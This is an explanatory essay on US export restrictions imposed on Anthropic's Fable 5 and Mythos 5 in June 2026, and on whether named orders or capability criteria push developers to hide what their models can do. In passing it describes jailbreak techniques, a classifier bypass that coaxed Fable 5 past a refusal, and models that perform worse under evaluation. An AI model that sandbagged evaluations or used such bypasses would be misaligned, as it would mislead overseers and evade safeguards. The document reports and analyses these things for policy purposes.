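# Restrictions on Named AI Models, Capability Criteria and the Incentive to Hide Capabilities

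## Two ways to restrict an AI model, and who knows what it can do

An AI model is a program that a company trains on very large amounts of data. Its abilities come from that training rather than from hand-written rules, which is one reason even its makers can be unsure what it can do. Some governments now worry that the strongest models could help people break into computer networks or make biological weapons. To limit who can use such a model, a government can either issue an order that names the model or its maker, or set a criterion and restrict every model that meets it. The choice affects fairness between companies. It can also affect how much companies disclose, because governments get most of their information about a new model from its maker, and companies notice how others are treated after sharing such information.

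### Names and criteria

A *named order* is a restriction on one identified developer or model, regardless of what other models can do. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued one to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The order was an is-informed letter, which the department uses to privately tell one company that it needs an export licence. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees.

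A *general criterion* applies to every model or firm that meets it. Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how strong a model's cyber abilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model", and officials measure those abilities with a classified set of tests. This criterion is general because any developer's model can meet it. It is a weak example of a restriction, though, because everything that follows from meeting it is voluntary. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the president expressly ruled out using that section of the order to create a mandatory licence.

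General criteria are not always public. The NSA's tests are secret, and CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), that the White House had not released the voluntary framework it finalised in August. An order that names a company can also be transparent. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Transformer's commentary on the June letter, criticises the government for publishing no threshold or technical finding and for allowing neither a challenge to the order's scope nor an independent review. A government could correct all of these faults and still be acting against one company by name.

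People arguing about the letter often confuse three kinds of restriction. An order against one firm binds only that firm, even if a rival has an equally capable model. A general rule about models applies regardless of who made the model, and usually depends on the model's test results (a *capability criterion*) or the number of arithmetic operations used to train it (a *compute threshold*). A general rule about firms, or *entity-based rule*, depends on features of the company such as its revenue or research spending, so it covers a large developer's harmless models as well as its dangerous ones. The letter to Anthropic concerns a firm, but it is not an entity-based rule, because no other firm can become subject to it.

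The distinction between the two approaches can blur over time. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the office of Representative Liccardo, describes an action against a single model that raises questions for the whole US industry. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, explains that each enforcement decision becomes a precedent, and enough precedents work like an unwritten rule. *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026), on the blog Schneier on Security, argues that the problem is the general rise of AI capabilities and that action against any one model won't help.

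### What a test of a frontier model measures

The models at issue are *frontier models*. The term's use in regulation owes a good deal to Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, who defined them in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples included letting a non-expert design a new biological weapon and enabling cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale. They wrote "could" because they wanted precautions to start before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous, since such capabilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed. They acknowledged that the definition was too imprecise to use in a regulation, and suggested the amount of computation used in training as a first rough way to identify models that need a closer look.

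Finding out what a model can do requires testing it. A benchmark scores the model on a fixed set of tasks. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and search for ways to get harmful results. Many developers have tied such tests to if-then commitments. For example, if a model turns out to be able to help a novice with a weapon, the developer must strengthen security and monitoring. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and they tightened their precautions. Such announcements are examples of *candour*, which here means telling the regulator or the public truthfully what a model can do and what has gone wrong with it.

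A test result depends heavily on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into getting a model to perform at its best. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, separates several sources of extra performance that lie outside the underlying model. One is the computation used while answering. With a technique that makes fuller use of it, a small Qwen model performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Another is the software around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first system of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw. A third is restricted assets, such as classified data on software vulnerabilities. The gain from these is hard to estimate from outside, but the paper cites research in which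 specialised data helped as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation.

A score is therefore closer to a lower bound on a model's ability than an upper bound. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers gave it little time and poor tools, and the score alone doesn't show which. Goemans and colleagues note that developers increasingly ask a narrower question, which is what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. This helps a regulator, who can at least specify the resources and time, but no developer can foresee everything that outsiders will build. The model itself can also be a source of error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which some models performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. This differs from *understatement*, in which a developer presents a model as less capable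 than the developer knows, or could easily find out, that the model is.

Capability also differs from the strength of a model's *safeguards*, the filters, refusals and monitoring that keep users away from its dangerous abilities. *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, a newsletter item from the Center for AI Safety, describes Mythos 5 as a version of Fable without the strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable to the public and offered Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations. The two models have the same underlying abilities, but users have to work harder to reach the dangerous ones in Fable.

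A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Researchers have got past safety training with methods as simple as putting a harmful request in the past tense, or splitting a task into steps that each look harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the success rate of such attacks as falling but still relatively high. A jailbreak is therefore mainly evidence about a model's safeguards. Testing a model with its safeguards off provides evidence about its capabilities, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has done this under agreements with the major developers. Hoefer observes that the US has no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions.

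Rule-writers have to decide whether they are regulating what a model can do or what the public can access. A developer can add a filter after release, but removing an ability from a trained model is much harder, and the effects of current "unlearning" methods often don't last. A rule about capability would treat Fable and Mythos 5 alike, while a rule about public access would treat them very differently and would let a developer keep a powerful model without safeguards in-house.

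### The developer knows first

The developer is the first to see a new model at work. Its staff watch the training, use early versions, run most of the tests and write the *system card*, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders cannot redo much of this because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell.

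*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines what the law does about this, focusing on *internal deployment*, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. Outsiders can learn about a product on the market from user complaints, researchers' tests and competitors' analysis. They have no such evidence about a model used only inside a company, so regulators cannot independently find out that it exists, let alone what it can do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require confidential summaries of risk from internal use, but neither requires the underlying test data or provides a way to check the summaries independently. A proposed federal law would let officials demand code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper contrast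 these rules with those for nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and for drug companies, which must hand over trial plans and results before and during testing.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding security flaws that only selected partners would get it. Politico then spoke to officials from eight national cyber agencies in Europe. Only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. In late May, Bloomberg reported in *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) that European Commission officials were still planning meetings to learn what the model could do. A Commission spokesman said the Commission would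 secure access if needed once enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

In Britain, by contrast, the AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and published an assessment the week after the announcement. So money, technical staff and good relations with the companies can narrow the gap. But The Decoder counts only three frontier models that the institute saw before their public launch, out of the 16 or more models it had tested by then. In the United States, the NSA has taken a key role in voluntary testing. One of its top officials said in August that the agency wants access to "all" models, but he did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

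A government may know more than the developer on some points. An intelligence agency can combine a model with secret data or equipment that no company has, and so find abilities that the company missed. But the agency needs access to the model to do this, and usually gets it because the developer agreed. Hoefer distinguishes restricting a model because it has a sensitive ability at all from restricting it because it gives an adversary something new. Judging whether an ability is new is even harder than finding it, because officials would need current knowledge of every comparable model in the world, and he doubts that the agencies have the technical capacity.

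### Silence and its price

The central claim is that a developer has more reason to stay silent about its own model when what it says raises the chance of a restriction. Staying silent can mean running fewer tests or publishing a less detailed system card. The claim is about incentives and does not predict that any particular company will lie.

Developers still have good reasons to disclose what their models can do. Warnings let defenders act. According to Transformer, the Firefox team used early access to Mythos Preview to fix 271 bugs in a single release. Warnings can also work as advertising, and OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's April announcement "fear-based marketing". The claim that restrictions give developers a reason to hide capabilities also depends on two further conditions. Officials must act on what developers tell them, and they must be unable to learn the same thing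 soon enough by another route. If the NSA tested every model before release with its own people and methods, a company would gain very little by keeping quiet.

People disagree about how well the June letter fits the claim. The forum post *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* argues that it fits because Anthropic had invited scrutiny by loudly flagging what Mythos could do, and the government then singled the company out. A commentator quoted in *The Once and Future Fable*, another post from that month, concluded that "the winning move is now to stay under the radar". These reactions come from onlookers and are not evidence of what any developer did next. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave as his reason a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters (2026), which saw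 a copy.

Two papers that do not discuss the letter give better support for the general mechanism. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should disclose much more. They accept, however, that a company may attract regulators' attention if it discloses that it runs highly autonomous models with little human oversight, and that publishing only summaries cannot remove this risk. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, reaches a similar result with a formal model in which a developer that issues a warning is penalized by a competitor speeding up. In that model, the developers with the most to lose from warning withhold their warnings more often.

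The opposing claim is that general criteria encourage the same behaviour. If a capability score determines whether a model is restricted, a developer can put less effort into elicitation and report the lower score without lying. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can choose not to ask whether its model is covered. Compute thresholds miss abilities that come from using more computation to produce answers rather than to train the model, and a rule about company size gives firms a reason to stay small, at least on paper. Much of the drafting also leaves developers discretion. In the EU, as Kwon and Casper point out, providers themselves judge which changes to a model are "material" enough to require a new assessment.

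Both claims can be true, in which case the dispute is over which kind of rule loses more information. That probably depends on how much of the testing the developer controls.

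## The US order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models

The June letter to Anthropic was the US government's first intervention to limit the release of a frontier model. Anthropic had spent the previous two months warning how dangerous its Mythos models could be, so the letter is the obvious case for checking whether a developer is penalised for candour. The people involved still disagree about some of what happened, including what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials in the hours before the letter arrived.

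### From the April warning to the shutdown

Anthropic announced its restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, nearly all without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic warned that if such abilities spread, they could severely damage economies, public safety and national security. It gave access to a group of large partners, including Amazon's cloud division, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. It was also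 discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

By June Anthropic thought its safeguards were good enough for a wider release, and on June 9 it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for dangerous requests. When a classifier blocked a request about hacking or biology, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered it instead. At least 95% of sessions involved no switch, according to early company data reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*.

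Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped Anthropic test these safeguards for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the total effort at thousands of hours. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. When it released the model, Anthropic said it expected people to find narrower ones.

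Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and its main cloud supplier, found one within days, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials on a call he had scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Two people familiar with Amazon gave this account to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

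Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read a copy of the research that Anthropic gave her. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* summarises her description of it. The researchers gave three Claude models batches of open-source code with known flaws and asked for a security review. Fable 5 refused at first, but the researchers used a series of manual steps to get it to write scripts that could test whether a repair worked. Moussouris considers this everyday work for a defender. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic mentioned only that the technique had identified a few minor, already known flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on June 30, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

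A person at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but no details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter imposing the licence requirement for foreign nationals arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

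Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) believed the department had never used this power before. The second concerns diversion to foreign military intelligence, the risk Lutnick gave as his reason for the order. Mayer Brown points out that the department had long advised companies that remote access to software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

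### Two accounts of June 12

David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, gave the government's side in a post on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that, according to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had got past the barrier between the consumer model and the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Sacks said that officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls after he declined. Sacks considered the refusal inconsistent with Anthropic's reputation for putting safety first. He also rejected the company's view that the jailbreak was minor, arguing that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition.

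Other officials complained mostly about the company's manner. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", and a person familiar with the calls claimed that the company had brushed off the government's concerns. Several of the outlet's sources said officials had made clear beforehand that this release would be the first test case for the new executive order on AI. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order against the two models would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix or pause the model. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows AI closely, quotes another Axios report in which a source suggested that the matter might come down to an "attitude fix".

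Anthropic's account differs on nearly every point. People close to the company say that the first call contained no technical details, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that nobody refused to fix anything. They also say that Anthropic had told the government about the June 9 release several times and that officials had not objected, and one of them told Reuters that the government had approved the release. In public, the company described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and repair its flaws. It argued that no leading developer could release anything if regulators recalled every model with a weakness this narrow.

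Officials and Anthropic agree that officials asked the company to take Fable 5 down and that the model was still up when the letter arrived. Anthropic has also said openly that the finding did not justify a recall, so it is fairly safe to say that the company resisted withdrawing the model. It is much less clear whether the company refused to repair it, because the repair that officials eventually accepted was a newly trained classifier, which Anthropic could hardly have produced in 90 minutes. The timing of the calls is also in dispute, since an official told Axios that the administration had spent hours on the phone with Anthropic early that Friday.

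On the technical question, the evidence favours Anthropic. Anthropic reran the Amazon report's tests on other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the report's one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outside experts who read the research reached similar conclusions. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk that other public models did not already pose.

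Stamos organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. More than 80 security executives and experts had signed it by June 14, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the number at nearly 150 two days later. They argued that other models could reproduce the findings and that defenders needed this kind of help. Many of them use such models at work, so they too had a stake in the outcome. They also described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", which conflicts with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. If the signatories are right, the company's warnings were somewhat exaggerated, and officials were reacting partly to that exaggeration.

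### How the controls ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff went to Washington that weekend. By Tuesday, June 16, the talks had stalled with the controls still in place, according to Herrera and Nolan. The press reported at the time that officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts consider such safeguards impossible for any current model.

Mythos 5, the more dangerous of the two models, came back first. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners use it again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic restored the model to a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline, even though it had much stronger safeguards. The sequence makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use these capabilities, since they could vet a short list of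 organisations but not the general public.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1. Published figures for the length of the episode differ. Bove (2026), writing in Fortune, put the restoration two weeks after the controls began, The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* described a freeze of roughly three weeks, and others give 18 or 19 days. Counted by date, the controls lasted 18 days, from June 12 to June 30, and the public went without Fable 5 for 19 days. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026) records the same start and end dates for the controls.

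To get there, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department had issued its order because of weakness in the old safeguards. According to Anthropic, researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

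With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The proposal has four measures:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain the technique

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. No such scale existed on June 12. Officials had about a day to judge how serious the report was, and they and the company had no agreed standard to argue from.

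### The request to OpenAI

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that only customers the administration approved, roughly 20 at first, could use it. OpenAI objected to such arrangements becoming the norm but described this one as a short step towards a wider release within weeks.

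OpenAI said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. But it acknowledged uncertainty about what people might achieve by combining Sol with other tools. Before the launch, OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken to Lutnick two days before the announcement.

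OpenAI had an easier time than Anthropic. Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties and had to withdraw a model that people were already using. OpenAI received a request and could plan a small launch in advance. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could have the newest models.

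### Did Anthropic's warnings cause the order?

The claim that the government punished candour depends on how it would have treated a developer that had the same model and the same bypass but had given fewer warnings. If that developer would have kept its model online, Anthropic was worse off for its warnings. Nobody can run this comparison, but several pieces of evidence are relevant.

Anthropic talked about danger more than its main rival, OpenAI, did. The Financial Times analysed the two companies' public statements, social media posts and articles from 2026, including those of their chief executives. The Korean outlet Digital Today reported that Anthropic used terms related to risk, regulation and safety about 5 times per 1,000 words, roughly eight times OpenAI's rate of 0.6. These rates measure only emphasis, and a company can mention risk constantly while revealing little about its models.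 Anthropic also spent part of the year in public disputes over government restrictions, which probably raised its count.

A remark by Sacks is more direct evidence, because it is about how officials understood the warnings. On a podcast in June, he recalled that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos", which he said had alarmed everyone and had some truth in it. "Cyber weapon" is Sacks's paraphrase, and he was defending the administration at the time. Still, the remark suggests that Anthropic's description shaped how officials saw the model before Amazon called. The digital-rights group EFF, which sides with Anthropic in court, agrees that the company contributed to public anxiety about Mythos.

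The choice of target supports the same conclusion. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, but the letter that followed covered only Anthropic's. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pass the bar Mythos had set, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration. This is a capability criterion of a sort, based on comparison with one company's product. Officials knew what that product could do largely because Anthropic had told them and the public. A policy expert in Washington gave Fox Business a related explanation, that a company that leads the public conversation on safety invites a tough response when it seems slow to act on a safety problem.

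The immediate trigger, however, was a report from outside Anthropic. Officials might have been less alarmed if Anthropic had published nothing about danger, but Amazon's researchers could still have found the bypass and Jassy could still have mentioned it. Silence would not have kept the model secret either, because Fortune had revealed its existence in March after a data leak, before the official announcement.

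Officials may also have decided to act before Amazon called. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarises a Washington Post report about who had access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had shown the administration 111 organisations that it planned to add, and then disclosed that about 50 more already had access, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, also reported that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the limits. Anthropic says officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak, and a source close to the company told Herrera and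 Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

Officials lost trust in Anthropic after it disclosed the extra organisations to them, but they were angry about what the company had done and about learning of it late. Telling them earlier would probably have served Anthropic better in this case.

Another possible explanation is an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and weapons that fire without human involvement. On February 27, President Trump announced that the government would blacklist the company, and the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk", according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). O'Brien and Toropin's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as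 ‘supply chain risk’* (2026) reports that the designation became official in early March. It barred the military from using Anthropic's models and defence contractors from using them in work for the Pentagon. No US company had received this label before. Anthropic called the designation legally unsound and a dangerous precedent for any company that negotiates with the government, and sued.

Many people see the June order as a continuation of the February dispute. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that the administration had been openly hostile to Anthropic and asked whether objective security concerns were behind the order. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the controls as selective treatment of a disfavoured firm. Sacks denies any connection. If the critics are right, the government was punishing a company for refusing contract terms. That might well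 make other companies more obedient, but it would give them little reason to hide what their models can do, because the February dispute was about permitted uses, not a disclosed capability.

OpenAI's experience weakens the claim further. It had warned far less than Anthropic, by the Financial Times count, and had introduced Sol in reassuring terms, yet it faced a restriction exactly two weeks after Anthropic did. The comparison is imperfect because the cases are linked. Officials were already on alert about powerful cyber models when Sol arrived, partly because of Mythos, so Anthropic's warnings may have contributed to OpenAI's restriction. OpenAI's gentler treatment is also consistent with a penalty for candour, but it is equally consistent with better political relations, or with OpenAI having had two weeks to see what happened to a rival that resisted.

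The warnings probably helped cause the order by teaching officials to think of Mythos as a weapon. The evidence that officials acted because Anthropic had been candid is much weaker, and the feud would explain the harsh treatment about as well. Much of the record comes from anonymous people defending their own side. The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined it, so outsiders relied on press reports and Anthropic's description. Internal records showing who proposed the controls, and when, would help a great deal. So would a second case, ideally a developer with a Mythos-level model, few public warnings and no quarrel with the White House.

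Whichever explanation is right, Anthropic's cooperation before the launch did not protect it. The company had notified officials of the release, let the government test the safeguards and said publicly that people would find jailbreaks. When somebody found one, the order still gave the company only 90 minutes to withdraw the model. A developer deciding how much to share with the government might reasonably conclude that sharing brings little benefit, even if it doubts that Anthropic's warnings led to the order.

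How other developers respond will depend on which explanation they believe. Those who blame the April announcement have a reason to describe their next model more blandly. Those who blame the Pentagon dispute may avoid fights with the administration and go on publishing as before. Those who blame Amazon's phone call may become more careful about which outsiders test their models. The public would then learn less, even if the developers' own reports stayed as frank as before.

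## When hiding a capability pays

Another developer deciding what to say about its next model needs only to guess how much an announcement would raise the chance of a restriction, and what a restriction would cost. It can do this without knowing why officials acted against Anthropic, which outsiders still disagree about. A short calculation, with invented figures and an imaginary developer that cares only about money, shows when such guesses favour silence. Economists have studied similar choices by sellers, company managers and factory directors since about 1980, and their work helps to show where the calculation holds and where it fails.

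### The choice under named orders

Suppose a developer discovers that its new model is very good at breaking into computer networks. Announcing this would attract customers and investors, which is worth B to the company. If the government restricts the model, the developer loses L through missed sales, delay and legal costs. Under a system of named orders, officials choose their targets case by case, based partly on what they have heard. Let rA be the chance of an order if the developer announces the capability, and rQ the chance if it keeps quiet. rQ is above zero because officials may hear about the model from someone else.

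On average, the developer gets B − rA × L from announcing and −rQ × L from silence. Announcing therefore pays only if

B > (rA − rQ) × L

Suppose B = $200m, L = $1,000m, rA = 0.30 and rQ = 0.05. Announcing the capability raises the chance of an order by 25 percentage points, which adds $250m to the developer's expected loss. That is more than the $200m gain from announcing, so the developer is $50m better off staying silent, even though the government would probably not restrict the model either way. This assumes the developer keeps the whole $200m after a restriction. If a restriction wiped out that gain as well, the developer would be $110m better off staying silent.

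The incentive to hide a capability depends on how much an announcement raises the chance of restriction, not on how often the government acts. A government that restricts 60% of announced models and 50% of unannounced ones is much harsher than the one in the example, but announcing adds only $100m to the developer's expected loss, so the developer announces. If officials act rarely, and only against companies that have drawn attention to themselves, a few orders can keep a whole industry from announcing capabilities. Developers must also estimate these chances from very few cases, so one prominent case can change their estimates a lot.

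### A criterion that relies on self-reporting

Now suppose the government gives up named orders and adopts a capability criterion, under which every model above a certain score on cyber tests faces the same restriction. Officials have no tests of their own and rely on developers to report their scores. If our developer is honest, it faces the restriction for certain and ends up with B − L, a loss of $800m. If it stays silent, officials discover the truth with probability d, and then impose the restriction and a fine, F. Its expected loss is d × (L + F). Candour pays if the fine is at least

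F = (L − B)/d − L

If the chance of discovery is 50%, the fine has to be $600m to make reporting a capability pay better than hiding it. At 80%, no fine is needed because the threat of the restriction is enough. The government can also reduce the loss for developers that report, for example by letting them keep some customers or by ending the restriction sooner. The table gives the smallest fine needed with and without such a reduction.

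| Chance that officials discover a hidden capability | Fine needed | Fine needed if those who report lose 30% less |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7,000m | $4,000m |
| 30% | $1,667m | $667m |
| 50% | $600m | none |
| 80% | none | none |

A larger discount can make up for a lower chance of discovery. Without a fine, disclosing a capability is worthwhile when the discount, the chance of discovery and the ratio of B to L add up to at least 100%. In the third row, these are 30%, 50% and 20%. With the same ratio, a government that finds only one hidden capability in ten would need a discount of 70%, which would greatly weaken the restriction.

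Without a fine or a discount, the criterion is equivalent to the named-order case with rA equal to 1 and rQ equal to d. At a 50% chance of discovery, an honest report raises the chance of a restriction by 50 points, compared with 25 under the named orders above. Staying silent is then worth $300m more to the company than honesty, instead of $50m more. A criterion without independent testing can therefore discourage candour more than named orders do, and on these figures it does so until officials can find three-quarters of hidden capabilities on their own. Supporters often cite equal treatment of companies as an advantage of general criteria, but it extends only to companies whose scores officials know.

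Fines can also discourage testing. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Suppose the $600m fine in the example applies only to developers that knew about the capability. An honest developer loses $800m, and one that knows and hides it also expects to lose $800m. A developer that suspects the capability but never runs the test faces a 50% chance of losing $1,000m and no fine, so it expects to lose $500m, which is $300m less than either of the others. To fix this, a regulator could require the tests and specify how much effort goes into them, or could fine developers for what they could easily have found out.

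A developer has no incentive to hide a capability when restriction does not depend on what the developer says. If officials test every model themselves and act only on their own results, rA equals rQ, and any commercial gain makes announcing worthwhile. This is true whether the government restricts companies by name or by general criteria, though naming companies might still be unfair in other ways.

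Another way to change the choice is to restrict models by default. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval regulation for frontier AI, modeled on aircraft certification. Under approval regulation, a company cannot legally market a product until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments, so a developer that discloses nothing cannot sell its model. The developer can still use the model itself, though, and *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, for instance inside the company, among the main difficulties. The developer also still benefits from experiments that make its model look harmless, so much depends on who designs and verifies them.

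### Why silence ought to give a developer away

The calculation treats rQ, the chance of a restriction after silence, as fixed. But if officials know that developers of dangerous models keep quiet, they should be suspicious of any developer that keeps quiet, which pushes rQ up towards rA and takes away the benefit of hiding.

Economists call this process unravelling. The best-known early version is in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981), which describes a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that each box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. He may withhold information but may not lie. If he says that a box has at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it has exactly six, because with seven he could have charged more by saying "at least seven". If he says nothing, they should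 conclude that the box is empty. Every seller with a better box than buyers would otherwise assume has a reason to speak, so in the end all sellers disclose their full count except those with empty boxes, and buyers can infer that from their silence.

Grossman chose assumptions that favor a dishonest seller, who has no competitors and will never meet the buyer again. The seller still ends up disclosing everything. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts to show a customer, provided the customer assumes the worst about any fact he leaves out. If this carried over to AI, a government could ban lying, treat every silent developer as dangerous, and wait for the developers of harmless models to come forward with proof.

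The argument doesn't carry over well to regulators, partly because a developer can prove strength more easily than weakness. The apple seller can prove that there are at least six apples by taking out six, but to prove that there are *at most* six he has to empty the whole box. Likewise, a developer can prove that its model can find a software flaw by having it find one, but a poor test result doesn't prove inability, because better elicitation might have produced a higher score. This causes no difficulty with customers, because developers want to prove strength to them. But the developers that ought to come forward first to a regulator are those with weak models, and they can't prove that their models are weak. A regulator that assumed the worst about developers that stayed silent would restrict many harmless models.

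Grossman's argument also requires that anyone can check the seller's statement afterwards at no cost. He contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because "best" is too vague. Many statements about AI risk are closer to the doctor's claim. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), AI companies that make voluntary safety commitments define the risks and choose the evaluation criteria themselves, with no common threshold for a dangerous capability. A company can therefore truthfully say that its model stayed below a threshold the company set itself.

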